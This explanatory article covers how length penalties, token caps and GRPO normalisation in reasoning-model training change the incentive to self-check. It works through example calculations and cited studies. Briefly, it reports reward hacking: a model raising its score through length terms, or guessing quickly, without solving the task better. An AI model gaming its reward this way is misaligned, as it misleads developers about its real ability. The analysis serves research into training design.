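# Length penalties and compute budgets in reasoning-model training, and their effect on self-checking

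## What are length penalties and compute budgets, and what counts as a verification step?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers use length penalties and compute budgets to keep that working short. A length penalty lowers the model's score during training as its output grows, while a compute budget limits how much text, how many tool calls or how much time the model may use. In part of the working, the model checks what it has already done, such as by redoing a sum or running a program's tests. These checks use text, tool calls and time like any other work, so length penalties and compute budgets apply to them too.

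### Tokens and what they cost

Language models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers bill output by the token. Before its final answer, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which can run to many pages. In *BeaconKV* (2026), four fairly small open models averaged between about 4,100 and 5,300 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of high-school competition problems, and between 13,500 and 14,700 on the harder AIME24 contest.

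The model produces these tokens one after another while the user waits. To produce each one, it uses a stored record of the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, which grows in direct proportion to the length of the text. *ThinKV* (2025) gives the example of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which needs 50 gigabytes of cache to write about 32,000 tokens for each of 32 requests at once. The model itself takes another 40 gigabytes, so the total exceeds the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip. Shrinking the cache can also speed up responses. When the Princeton researchers behind *AbridgeKV* (2026) made it 3.5 times smaller, a fully loaded chip finished each problem 3.2 times faster. Users notice response time, but it depends on the hardware and serving software, so most research on shorter reasoning reports tokens instead, as Zhu and Li (2025) point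 out in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*.

Long outputs also make training more expensive, because the model learns by generating many long attempts. Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), put the cost of reinforcement learning for its larger model at $2.6 million. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, and generating them took 43.8% of the computation. Developers therefore have a reason to want shorter output even before customers use the model.

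### How a model learns from a group of attempts

Most reasoning models learn to produce long chains of thought through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task, an automatic test scores the final answer, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely. The test might compare a number with an answer key or run unit tests on code. One complete attempt, including any tool calls, is called a rollout.

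A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts that the model writes for the same prompt. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a simple version of the rule, in which a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

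Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", the right answer is 408, and the model writes four rollouts.

| Rollout | What the model does | Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works the sum once, answers 408 | 60 | 1 | +0.25 |
| B | Gets 408, works the sum again, answers 408 | 120 | 1 | +0.25 |
| C | Gets 398, works the sum again, finds the slip, answers 408 | 150 | 1 | +0.25 |
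| D | Gets 398, answers 398 | 60 | 0 | −0.75 |

The average reward is 0.75, so A, B and C are each 0.25 above it and D is 0.75 below. Basic GRPO then gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the recheck in B, which changed nothing, is reinforced exactly as much as the recheck in C, which corrected the answer. If all four rollouts had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have provided no learning signal. Xiaomi's team filters such groups out.

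If the reward now falls slightly with each token, A scores higher than B, as the developer wanted. A also scores higher than C, which loses the most reward because finding and fixing a slip takes more text than confirming a right answer. Much of the dispute about length penalties concerns these two effects.

### Four kinds of pressure

Developers bring cost into training in four main ways:

- A length penalty is a term in the reward that falls as the output gets longer.
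- A token cap is a hard limit on the length of a rollout, and the training system cuts off any rollout that reaches it (truncation) and usually scores it as a failure.
- A charge on tool calls takes something off the reward for each search, program run or other action.
- A time limit stops a rollout that takes too long, while a reward for speed pays more for finishing early.

All of these appear in recent work, often together. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a length penalty and stricter token limits, citing deployment cost and latency. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used a cap of 8,192 tokens but no length term, and its rollouts still got shorter early in training. In *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026), a model that searches a collection of images incurs a fixed penalty for each search step.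 *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), on training AI judges of code, tracks how many rollouts run out of time, and a length penalty reduced that number. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) allows compute budgets in tokens, steps or tool calls, and varies the size of the budget from one episode to the next.

An effort setting, unlike a length penalty, is applied after training and controls how much a finished model reasons about a request. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, recommends lowering this setting when a model thinks for too long. A user can raise the setting again, but nobody outside the developer can undo the effect of a length penalty on a trained model.

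### What counts as a verification step

A verification step is any reasoning or action whose purpose is to test work already done. A model that searches the web for a population figure is gathering information, but if it has already written the figure down and searches to see whether it is right, it is verifying. Yue, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Don't Overthink It*, a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where a model turns back on its own work. But a model can write "let me double-check" and then just restate its last line, so counting such words measures verification only roughly.

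An internal check consists only of further reasoning, like the second pass through 17 × 24. An external check uses a tool to get new evidence, as when a model changes a function in a program and then runs the test suite. An internal check can repeat the mistake it is meant to find, because a model that misremembers a formula will probably misremember it the second time too. A test suite can return a result that the model's reasoning did not predict. For this reason, Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code, its programming agent, recommend giving the model a check it can run. But a test suite can also miss a bug the change introduced, and each external check adds waiting time and fills the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once, with tool output.

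Checks also differ in their outcome. A confirmatory check leaves the answer unchanged, as in rollout B, while a corrective check leads the model to fix a wrong answer or step, as in rollout C. Internal and external checks can each be either kind. For example, if the model edits a date function, runs forty tests and they all pass, the run is an external confirmatory check. If one test fails on leap years and the model repairs the function, the same run is corrective.

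A check can be labeled confirmatory only after it has run, so the label wasn't available when the model decided to run the forty tests. Suppose a recheck uses 100 tokens and catches an error one time in twenty. Nineteen of twenty rechecks are then confirmatory, and catching each error takes an average of 2,000 tokens. That is excessive for a homework sum but easily justified for a drug dose. A high share of confirmatory checks therefore doesn't show, by itself, that a model checks too much.

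A model can also reach the right answer, doubt it, and reason its way to a wrong one, which is a worse outcome than confirmation. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls this harmful overthinking and distinguishes it from merely verbose overthinking, in which the extra reasoning uses tokens but doesn't change the right answer.

### Overthinking, and two worries about it

Developers call reasoning "overthinking" when it continues after it has stopped improving the answer. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was the first comprehensive study of it. In its best-known example, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, solved 2 + 3 thirteen times in one response. It checked the addition by subtracting, and converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens, but the whole response took 901.

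Newer models still do a version of this. The five models in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) generated between 41% and 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. DeepSeek observed that V3.2 "frequently engages in redundant self-verification" on some tool-use tasks, so much that it exceeded its 128,000-token limit and scored lower. Excess checking can therefore reduce accuracy as well as increase cost. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5* uses the word "over-verification" and advises developers to delete instructions such as "double-check your answer", because the model already checks its work unprompted and the instructions add tokens without improving quality.

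Definitions of overthinking differ over where it starts. *Thinking Past the Answer* counts everything after the first correct answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* counts from the first step where the model's trial answer matches its final one, whether or not that answer is correct. Both rules use information the model lacks while it is working, either the answer key or the final answer it will reach. Both therefore class every confirmatory check of a finished answer as surplus, including checks that any careful person would have made. They are good measures of how many tokens a model might have saved with perfect foresight, but weaker evidence of how many it should have saved given what it knew at the time.

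This leads to two worries, and many researchers hold both. One is that models waste tokens on empty rechecking, and that developers should train the habit out of them. The other is that such training also removes the checks that catch mistakes. Yue and colleagues describe the field's goal as shorter reasoning that keeps accuracy and "reflective behavior" intact. *Know When to Stop* (2026) proposes to discourage self-reflection that ends in wrong answers while preserving the kind that corrects errors. Its evidence comes from 960 chains of thought on the AIME 2024 contest, where wrong attempts contained more recalculation and more self-contradiction than right attempts of similar length. Bad rechecking may cause wrong answers, or models may recheck more when their reasoning has already gone wrong. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

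Developers also report the opposite failure. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5 runs "some risk of under-thinking" on moderately complex tasks at low effort settings.

### What a model could lose

"Training removed the model's self-checks" could describe three quite different changes.

The simplest loss is that the model checks less often. If a model that used to recheck every line now rechecks every third line, and the missing checks were all like the one in rollout B, it has lost nothing else. Training could also damage the model's judgement of when to check, so that it might make as many checks as before but check easy sums and skip the step where it was guessing. Finally, training could weaken the model's ability to correct errors, so that it looks again at a wrong step but no longer sees what is wrong, or can't repair it.

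Each loss needs its own test. A researcher can detect a fall in frequency by counting checks, assess judgement by comparing where the checks fall with where the errors are, and assess ability by planting an error and asking the model to look for it. A benchmark score doesn't separate the three losses, and it can hold steady through all of them if the model's first attempts also improve. The remedies would differ too. An instruction or a higher effort setting might well bring back checks that the model has merely stopped making, but is unlikely to restore a skill it no longer has.

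There is some reason to expect a length penalty to affect ability the least of the three. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) survey research on how these models work internally. They conclude that models already have basic reasoning abilities before reinforcement learning begins, apparently including backtracking from a mistake, and that the training mostly teaches them when to use these abilities. If so, a length penalty may also mainly change when models use them. This is an extrapolation, since the survey is not about length penalties, and it also cites work in which reinforcement learning produced solutions that the original model lacked. But the survey does report a consistent finding that models often have an internal signal of whether their current answer is correct, yet keep rechecking because they use that signal poorly.

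## How does a length penalty put a price on a check?

A length penalty has no separate term for checking, so whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy it adds and how much its tokens reduce the reward. Developers calculate this reduction in several ways, so the same check can reduce the reward only slightly under one formula and by far more than the added accuracy can offset under another.

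For example, a model's first answer to a certain kind of problem might be right 90% of the time, and an optional 500-token check might correct 40% of wrong answers and spoil 1% of right ones. In 1,000 attempts, the check would correct 40 of the 100 wrong answers and spoil 9 of the 900 right ones, raising accuracy from 90% to 93.1%. In the other 951 attempts, it would only add length.

### A flat charge per token

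Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, write the conventional penalty as a charge proportional to length:

reward = correct − β × length

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is the penalty per token. The check raises the expected value of "correct" by 0.031 and adds a penalty of 500β, so the gain equals the penalty when β is 0.031 ÷ 500, or 0.000062. If β is 0.0001, the penalty is 0.05, and a model that maximised this reward perfectly would skip the check and lose the three points of accuracy.

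There is nothing irrational about that. A developer who picks β is setting an exchange rate between accuracy and tokens, and a check that costs more than it earns at that rate is overthinking by the developer's own standard. But the rate is hard to choose well, because the break-even point moves with the model's accuracy. With the same repair and spoiling rates, it looks like this:

| First answer right | Right after the check | Highest charge per token at which the check pays |
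|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.5% | 0.00039 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 0.000062 |
| 99% | 98.4% | none |

When more than about 97.6% of first answers are right, this check does more harm than good, even without a length penalty. Developers rarely know these rates beforehand, and the rates shift as training improves the first answers.

Some designs penalise length only in right answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which a right answer earns 1 minus its length penalty and a wrong answer earns 0. This hardly changes the break-even rate for a first answer of 1,000 tokens, but changes it a lot for long answers, which is one form of what Peng and colleagues call the "difficulty-penalty mismatch". Hard problems need longer working, so a fixed penalty per token takes more from right answers to hard problems than to easy ones. At 0.000062 per token, a right answer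 of 600 tokens keeps 96% of its reward and one of 14,000 tokens keeps 13%. Beyond about 16,000 tokens, a right answer earns less than a wrong one. If a developer lowers the penalty per token to protect those long solutions, it barely discourages padding in short ones.

Checks on hard problems are also worth more, as the table shows, so a flat penalty rate still leaves the valuable ones worth doing if it applies to every answer. Peng and colleagues are right to worry about penalizing only right answers, because an answer rescued by a check then earns only the reward left after the penalty. With a 14,000-token first attempt that is right half the time, the break-even penalty rate for the check falls from 0.00039 to about 0.000063, even though the check still adds 19.5 points of accuracy.

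### Charges relative to other rollouts

To avoid punishing hard problems for being hard, several methods compare each rollout with others written for the same prompt. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, sample eight rollouts, pick out the right ones, and calculate the average and the standard deviation (the typical spread) of their lengths. Each right answer's length then becomes a number z, which counts how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average. The reward is:

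reward = correct × (1 − α × σ(z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any z into a number between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The constant α, which is below 1, caps the share of the reward that a response can lose for its length, so even a very long right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

Suppose α is 0.4. A correct rollout of average length loses 20% of its reward, so the expected reward without the check is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the check moves the rollout from z = 0 to z = 0.2, the share of reward a correct answer keeps falls to 0.780, and the model needs 92.3% accuracy to match 0.72. The check raises accuracy to 93.1%, so it increases expected reward. If the check instead moves the rollout from z = −1 to z = +1, the share falls from 0.892 to 0.708, and breaking even would take over 113% accuracy. Even a check that corrected every error and spoiled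 no correct answers would therefore lower expected reward.

The check adds 500 tokens in both cases, but the formula penalizes it according to how much the lengths of right answers vary. The penalty is small when their standard deviation is 2,500 tokens, and too large for the check to be worthwhile when it is 250. This is roughly what a developer would want if uniform length means that the problem is routine. But lengths can also be uniform because the model makes the same quick attempt every time and gets it wrong fairly often.

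The penalty for Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is instead based on the shortest and longest rollouts in the group. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lists its formula alongside several others. A right answer gets a length score of 0.5 minus its position in the range, where the shortest rollout has position 0 and the longest has position 1. A wrong answer gets the same score if that score is negative, and 0 otherwise. Training multiplies the score by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. The shortest and longest right answers can therefore differ by a full point before weighting, whether they are 10,000 tokens apart or 10. If the example's check moves a rollout from position 0.5 to 0.6, it raises the expected reward at any weight below 0.31. If it moves the rollout from shortest to longest, the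 weight has to be below 0.033.

*ERR+* (2026) uses another relative formula, which standardises length over all the rollouts in a group, right and wrong, and passes the result through a bounded curve so that one very long rollout can't flatten the differences among the rest. It compares lengths within the group on the grounds that average length is a rough measure of difficulty that requires no labelling of the problems. Li and colleagues propose multiplying the reward by 1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length). In a group averaging 2,500 tokens, the example's check would raise the expected reward of an average-length rollout as long as α stayed below about 0.21.

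### A charge for missing a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the length in the prompt. Each training problem ends with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and the reward is:

reward = correct − 0.0003 × (distance from the requested length)

Missing the target by 500 tokens lowers the reward by 0.15, nearly five times the value of the example's check. So a model that has already reached its target should skip the check. But if the first answer is 500 tokens short of the target, the check's length alone raises the reward by 0.15, as would 500 tokens of filler. Aggarwal and Welleck note that this reward pushes the model toward the requested length even when a shorter solution would do.

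A second version, L1-Max, learns to treat the requested length as a ceiling. A right answer earns a reward of 0.5 if it is exactly the target length, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer, within limits of 0 and 1. Even a check that fits within the budget usually lowers this reward, because it uses tokens that would have raised the reward if left unused. At the same rate of 0.0003 per token, the reward reaches 1 when the answer is about 1,667 tokens under the target, so a check doesn't lower the reward if it leaves at least that many tokens unused.

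| Penalty | What the 500-token check does | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Flat charge on every answer | Adds 500 tokens | β below 0.000062 |
| Sigmoid, right answers only | Moves z from 0 to 0.2 | α below about 0.50 |
| Sigmoid, right answers only | Moves z from −1 to +1 | α below about 0.07 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moves from the middle to a tenth further along the range | Weight below 0.31 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moves from shortest to longest | Weight below 0.033 |
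| L1, exact length | Overshoots the target by 500 | Never, at 0.0003 per token |
| L1, exact length | Fills a 500-token shortfall | Always |

Arora and Zanette tried α at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. On a problem where response lengths vary little, the example's check would be worth making only at 0.05.

### Brevity as a race

Under a relative penalty, the effect of a check on a rollout's reward depends on what the other rollouts do. In the tightly bunched group with α at 0.4, if every rollout includes the check, one of average length has an expected reward of 0.931 × 0.8, or 0.745. If a single rollout leaves the check out, its length falls two standard deviations below the average and its expected reward rises to about 0.857. Training reinforces that rollout, and skipping spreads. Once every rollout skips the check, the average length has dropped by 500 tokens and skipping no longer makes a rollout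 shorter than the others. The expected reward is then 0.72, lower than at the start, even though each switch to skipping raised that rollout's expected reward.

A flat length penalty can't produce this outcome, because skipping a check reduces the penalty by the same amount whatever the other rollouts do. So if skipping is worthwhile for one rollout, it is worthwhile for all of them.

In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that when a response's reward depends on its groupmates, GRPO's average update credits the response with its own reward minus a fraction of its groupmates' total expected reward. With eight rollouts, the fraction is a seventh. A response therefore gains by lowering the others' scores. Gao and colleagues studied rewards for diverse answers and did not test length penalties, but their theorem requires only that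 the reward treat all groupmates alike, which the relative penalties above do. A short correct answer lowers the average length, which reduces the rewards of its longer groupmates and earns it a little extra credit. This makes the race slightly worse, though most of the race comes from the reward formula itself.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) makes a different objection, that standardised lengths hide how long an answer actually is. A rollout of 90 tokens in a group averaging 60 can get the same z as one of 9,000 tokens in a group averaging 6,000. The paper therefore uses the multiplier 1 + α ÷ length^γ, which depends on raw length. With γ at 1, a 500-token check halves the brevity bonus on a 500-token answer but reduces it by only about 5% on a 10,000-token answer. Brevity then matters mostly on short answers, and a rollout's bonus doesn't depend on how long the others in its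 group are.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original form of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division, rather than the subtraction, as the step that changes what the training optimises. When rewards are only 1 or 0 and every rollout is right, the division does no harm because the rewards are all the same. A length penalty gives correct rollouts of different lengths different rewards, and the division magnifies those differences.

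Suppose four rollouts are all correct. Two stop at 1,000 tokens, and two include the check and stop at 1,500. With a flat penalty of 0.00001 per token, about a sixth of the break-even rate, the rewards are 0.99 and 0.985. Subtracting the average leaves +0.0025 and −0.0025. The standard deviation is also 0.0025, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1. A penalty ten times larger would multiply both the differences and the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages would not change.

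| Group of four | Charge per token | Reward lost by checking | Advantage lost by checking, after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 2 |
| All right | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Three right, one wrong | 0.00001 | 0.005 | about 0.012 |

A single wrong answer makes the length difference have almost no effect on the advantages again, because the gap between right and wrong then dominates the standard deviation. Arora and Zanette worked out a more general case, in which all the rollouts are right and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest then gets an advantage of √3, about 1.73, whatever α is. Chang and colleagues derive the same cancellation for a linear penalty. The cancellation holds as long as the reward differences are much larger than the tiny constant GRPO adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

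Groups in which every rollout is correct are common. If every problem were like the one in the example, all eight rollouts in a group would be correct 56% of the time with the check and 43% without it. In an experiment with a token cap, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *DLER* that by the middle and later stages of training, nearly 40% of prompts had all 16 rollouts correct and within the cap.

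This overturns the break-even calculation. In a group of eight, turning a wrong answer into a right one raises its standardised advantage by at most about 2.6, so the check's extra 3.1 points of accuracy add less than 0.1 on average. In roughly half of the groups, where every answer is right, the check's length lowers the advantage by about 2 if half of the rollouts check and half don't. The check therefore loses far more advantage than it gains, even though the length penalty is only a sixth of what would deter a model that simply maximised reward. Corrective checks also lose advantage, since a rollout that repairs a slip is probably the longest right answer in its group.

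The experiments mostly agree with the algebra. When Arora and Zanette added the division to their own method, length dropped quickly and accuracy dropped with it. Without the division, raising α shortened the output gradually. Li and colleagues, who define GRPO with the division, tested the same sigmoid penalty at α = 0.01 and α = 0.2. This twentyfold increase barely changed the average length on MATH-500, which went from 1,349 to 1,265 tokens. But the coefficient still matters over a whole training run, because it affects mixed groups. Chang and colleagues trained one model with ordinary GRPO at two penalty strengths, and the weaker setting gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length.

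Developers have several ways around the problem. Arora and Zanette subtract the average reward of the other rollouts without dividing. Dr. GRPO, a revision of GRPO, also omits the division. Liu and colleagues divide by the standard deviation across the whole training batch, which mixes easy and hard prompts. In a batch of problems like the example's, that would shrink the advantage lost by checking from 2 to about 0.02. Chang and colleagues switch to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong (it also has a penalty near the token cap). The filter has to test for correctness rather than identical rewards, because the length term makes the rewards within these groups differ. Discarding the groups also means that the easiest problems, where a second look is least likely to help, don't train the model to be brief.

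Dividing by the standard deviation can help with a problem that Peng and colleagues point out. When only correct answers carry a length penalty, the wrong answers in the group distort the comparison. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, each with 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. Each correct rollout earns 0.6 and the group averages 0.15, so the advantage of a correct answer is 0.45. Without the penalty it would be 0.75. Peng and colleagues describe this as over-penalising correct solutions, which is fair, though the distortion doesn't change which of two correct answers training prefers. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the shrinkage in this case, because the penalty scales every reward by the same factor. Peng and colleagues instead calculate the length advantage separately, among correct answers only.

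### When wrong answers also earn reward for brevity

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) penalizes wrong answers as well as right ones for their length. It gives the sensible reason that a model shouldn't waste tokens on a problem it can't solve. But the model can't identify those problems in advance, and the penalty gives it an incentive to guess quickly on any problem that takes long working.

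At the example's break-even rate, the penalty for a 10,000-token attempt is 0.62. If an instant guess has a 1% chance of being right, the full attempt has to succeed more than 63% of the time to have the higher expected reward. The model solves some contest problems only half the time, so guessing is better on those. If the penalty applies only to right answers, the full attempt is better on the same problems, with an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.38, or 0.19, against 0.01 for the guess.

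Dividing by the standard deviation adds to this pressure. When every rollout in a group is wrong, a penalty applied only to right answers gives no signal, but a penalty applied to all answers rewards the shortest wrong one at full strength. All-wrong groups are rare on moderately hard problems, making up about 2.8% of groups of 16 when the model is right 20% of the time, but they make up 44% when it is right 5% of the time. Training would therefore teach the model to stop sooner on the problems where checking the first answer matters most.

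Kimi's formula and *ERR+* take a middle course. A short wrong answer gets no bonus, but a long one still loses reward, so training on a group of all-wrong answers still discourages length. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that shortening wrong answers in this way invites reward hacking, where the model raises its score without doing the task better. In tests by Li and colleagues, training with Kimi's penalty collapsed, and they blame the added length term, which a model can increase without solving anything. Kimi k1.5 itself trained successfully, but its developers started without the penalty and introduced it later, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether training succeeds.

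Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for 1,200 steps under different rewards, with everything else the same. With a flat penalty on all answers, the model's score on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 68.0%, and its average output fell from 5,553 tokens to 561. The penalty was 0.3 for a full 8,192-token rollout, or about 0.000037 per token. A 500-token check would have reduced the reward by 0.018, so the model should have kept the check in the example. At step 400 the model still scored 86.8% and averaged 3,279 tokens, so a developer who stopped training then would have thought the penalty had worked.

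Lee and colleagues report that all eight methods with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six others, and conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers is the main cause. Their printed formulas don't fully support this. Only the flat penalty penalises a long wrong answer more than a short one. The others either ignore the length of wrong answers or, as written, favour longer ones. Lee and colleagues also argue that advantages grow without limit as the lengths in an all-wrong group converge, but by their own equation the advantage in a group of two is always exactly 1. Nearly all the collapsed runs combine a continuous reward for short right answers with GRPO's division. Two other runs used a fixed bonus to reward brevity in right answers only. One of them also collapsed, ending at 59.6% with 591 tokens, while the other finished at 84.4% with 2,255.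 The arithmetic of guessing is still a good reason to leave wrong answers out of the penalty, but leaving them out isn't enough to make training stable.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward applied only to right answers with one applied to all answers. The second led to lower accuracy and longer output. The paper's explanation is that short wrong answers and long right ones ended up with similar rewards, which weakened the incentive to shorten the right ones. So rewarding short wrong answers can make a length reward less effective without causing the model to collapse into guessing. In an early experiment in *Think Right* (2025), favouring shorter rollouts drastically cut both length and accuracy. The version the paper adopted rewards brevity only in right answers, but it also softens the penalty for rollouts longer than the median, so either change may have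 helped.

### What the example leaves out

Training reinforces whatever the short, correct rollouts have in common, without the model calculating the example's trade-off between 3.1 points of accuracy and 500 tokens. These rollouts tend to stop soon after reaching an answer, but they may also skip intermediate steps, leave assumptions unstated, or reach the right answer by luck on the first try.

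A check's effect on length is also easier to detect than its effect on accuracy. In the example, a check lengthens every rollout that includes it but changes whether the answer is right in only about five of 100. Averaging over enough rollouts measures both effects correctly, but in a group of eight, the check will usually cause a clear difference in length and none in accuracy. A penalty strong enough to shorten output quickly can therefore remove the habit of checking before training has sampled many rollouts in which checking helped.

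A model also learns a single policy for all problems. If stopping early increases reward on the easy problems that fill much of a training batch, the model can carry that habit over to problems where its first answer is often wrong. Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty preserves accuracy, but their proof assumes an idealised model that can set its responses to each prompt independently and has a right answer available for each one. The best such model is always right on the first attempt, so a check would find no errors.

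## How do token caps discourage checking without any written penalty?

A token cap can penalize checking even when the reward has no term for length. If a model has worked out the right answer but is still checking it when it reaches the cap, it usually loses the whole reward. Limits on turns or running time have the same effect.

The check in the earlier example raised accuracy from 90% to 93.1%. Suppose that 2% of rollouts reach the cap without the check and 8% reach it with the check. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to be cut off, the check lowers the expected reward from 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 to 0.931 × 0.92 = 0.857. A model that maximised this reward would skip the check, even though the reward includes no explicit penalty for its 500 tokens. The check would raise the expected reward only if fewer than about 5.3% of rollouts that included it reached the cap.

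The extra 6% are rollouts that would otherwise have finished within 500 tokens of the cap. The check doesn't affect whether earlier-finishing rollouts are cut off. A model that solves a problem in 3,000 tokens under a cap of 16,000 could recheck its answer ten times and still finish, so on easy problems a cap discourages checking less than a per-token penalty does. But long rollouts mostly come from hard problems, where checks help most. When the first answer is right only half the time, the same check raises the expected reward unless it cuts the share of rollouts that finish by more than about 28%. A tight cap can easily cause a larger drop. The model also usually has no running count of its tokens, so it can't simply learn to check whenever there is room.

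### What training does with truncated rollouts

Suppose eight rollouts reach the right answer at about the same point. Four stop there and score 1, while the other four begin a recheck, hit the cap and score 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then makes every token in the truncated rollouts less likely, including the correct working that came before the recheck. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that scoring truncated rollouts as failures penalizes sound reasoning only because it is long.

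If every rollout in a group hits the cap, the group provides no signal. Liu and colleagues found in *DLER* that early in training, all 16 rollouts scored zero for nearly half of the prompts, mostly because all 16 were too long. The model therefore learned mainly from problems it could already solve briefly.

Reinforcement learning tends to increase checking when length isn't the main cause of failure. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) found that words associated with checking became more common during training, both before and after the right answer first appeared. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest this happens because discouraging short failed attempts moves probability to longer attempts, such as ones that verify a calculation once more. Under a tight cap, many of the failed attempts are the long ones, so the same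 update moves probability to shorter attempts. Setlur and colleagues report that training on hard problems with short limits often discourages exploration altogether, because the model must commit to an answer too soon.

### DAPO's gradual penalty

*DAPO* replaces the sudden loss of reward at the cap with a penalty that grows over the last stretch before it. If L is the cap and C is the length of that stretch, the penalty is:

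- 0, when the length is at most L − C
- (L − C − length) ÷ C, when the length is between L − C and L
- −1, when the length is greater than L

In the experiments, L was 20,480 tokens and C was 4,096, so the penalty started at 16,384 tokens. Training adds this penalty to a reward of 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one. A right answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between 16,384 and L, loses 0.5 and scores 0.5.

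Inside the stretch, a 500-token check lowers the reward by 0.122. A right answer scores 2 more than a wrong one, so a check that raises accuracy from 90% to 93.1% adds only 0.062 to the expected reward and isn't worth making there. A check that raises accuracy from 50% to 69.5% adds 0.39, which is more than the penalty. The gradual penalty can therefore preserve a valuable check that a hard cap would have made too risky, provided the stretch is long enough to hold it.

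*DAPO* reports the AIME 2024 score after each successive change to the training system. The base version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 30% when trained with ordinary GRPO. Leaving truncated rollouts out of the update raised the score to 36%, another change raised it to 38%, and the gradual penalty raised it to 41%. The finished system scored 50%. Treating truncated rollouts more carefully clearly helped, but these scores don't measure whether the model kept more of its checks.

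### Budget internalization

A token cap used in training can still affect a model in use, when the cap no longer applies. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models (Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B) with GRPO, then gave them far more tokens than they had been allowed in training. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong or truncated one, with no length term.

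The main training set was DeepScaleR, a set of competition math problems. Qwen had a cap of 4k or 8k tokens, and the other two models had a cap of 1k or 2k. These caps were deliberately tight. Before training, Qwen ran past 8k tokens on 95% of its attempts at problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. The table gives Qwen's accuracy on those problems, in percent, averaged over three training runs for each cap.

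| Tokens allowed in the test | Before training | Trained with 4k cap | Trained with 8k cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 1.1 | 35.9 | 24.3 |
| 8k | 7.8 | 44.3 | 50.2 |
| 16k | 38.9 | 47.6 | 53.7 |
| 32k | 65.6 | 48.1 | 53.7 |
| 64k | 78.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 |

The model trained under the 4k cap scored 34.8 points higher than the original when allowed 4k tokens, but 30.2 points lower when allowed 64k. Gemma and Nemotron followed the same pattern, gaining 10.9 to 23.3 points at the training cap and losing 13.1 to 25.4 points at 16k. The reversal also appeared in all 18 runs on DeepScaleR. A developer who tested only at the training cap would have seen a large improvement and missed the loss at higher token limits.

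The trained models hardly used the extra allowance. With 64k tokens available, the original Qwen averaged 27,320 tokens on AIME, while the versions trained with 4k and 8k caps averaged 4,970 and 6,220. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this pattern budget internalization. Above the training cap, the trained model's length and accuracy level off, while the original model's keep rising. The same thing happened in training on Reasoning Gym, a collection of 104 kinds of automatically generated puzzles, where Qwen with a 4k cap gained 31.1 points at 4k and lost 25.0 at 64k.

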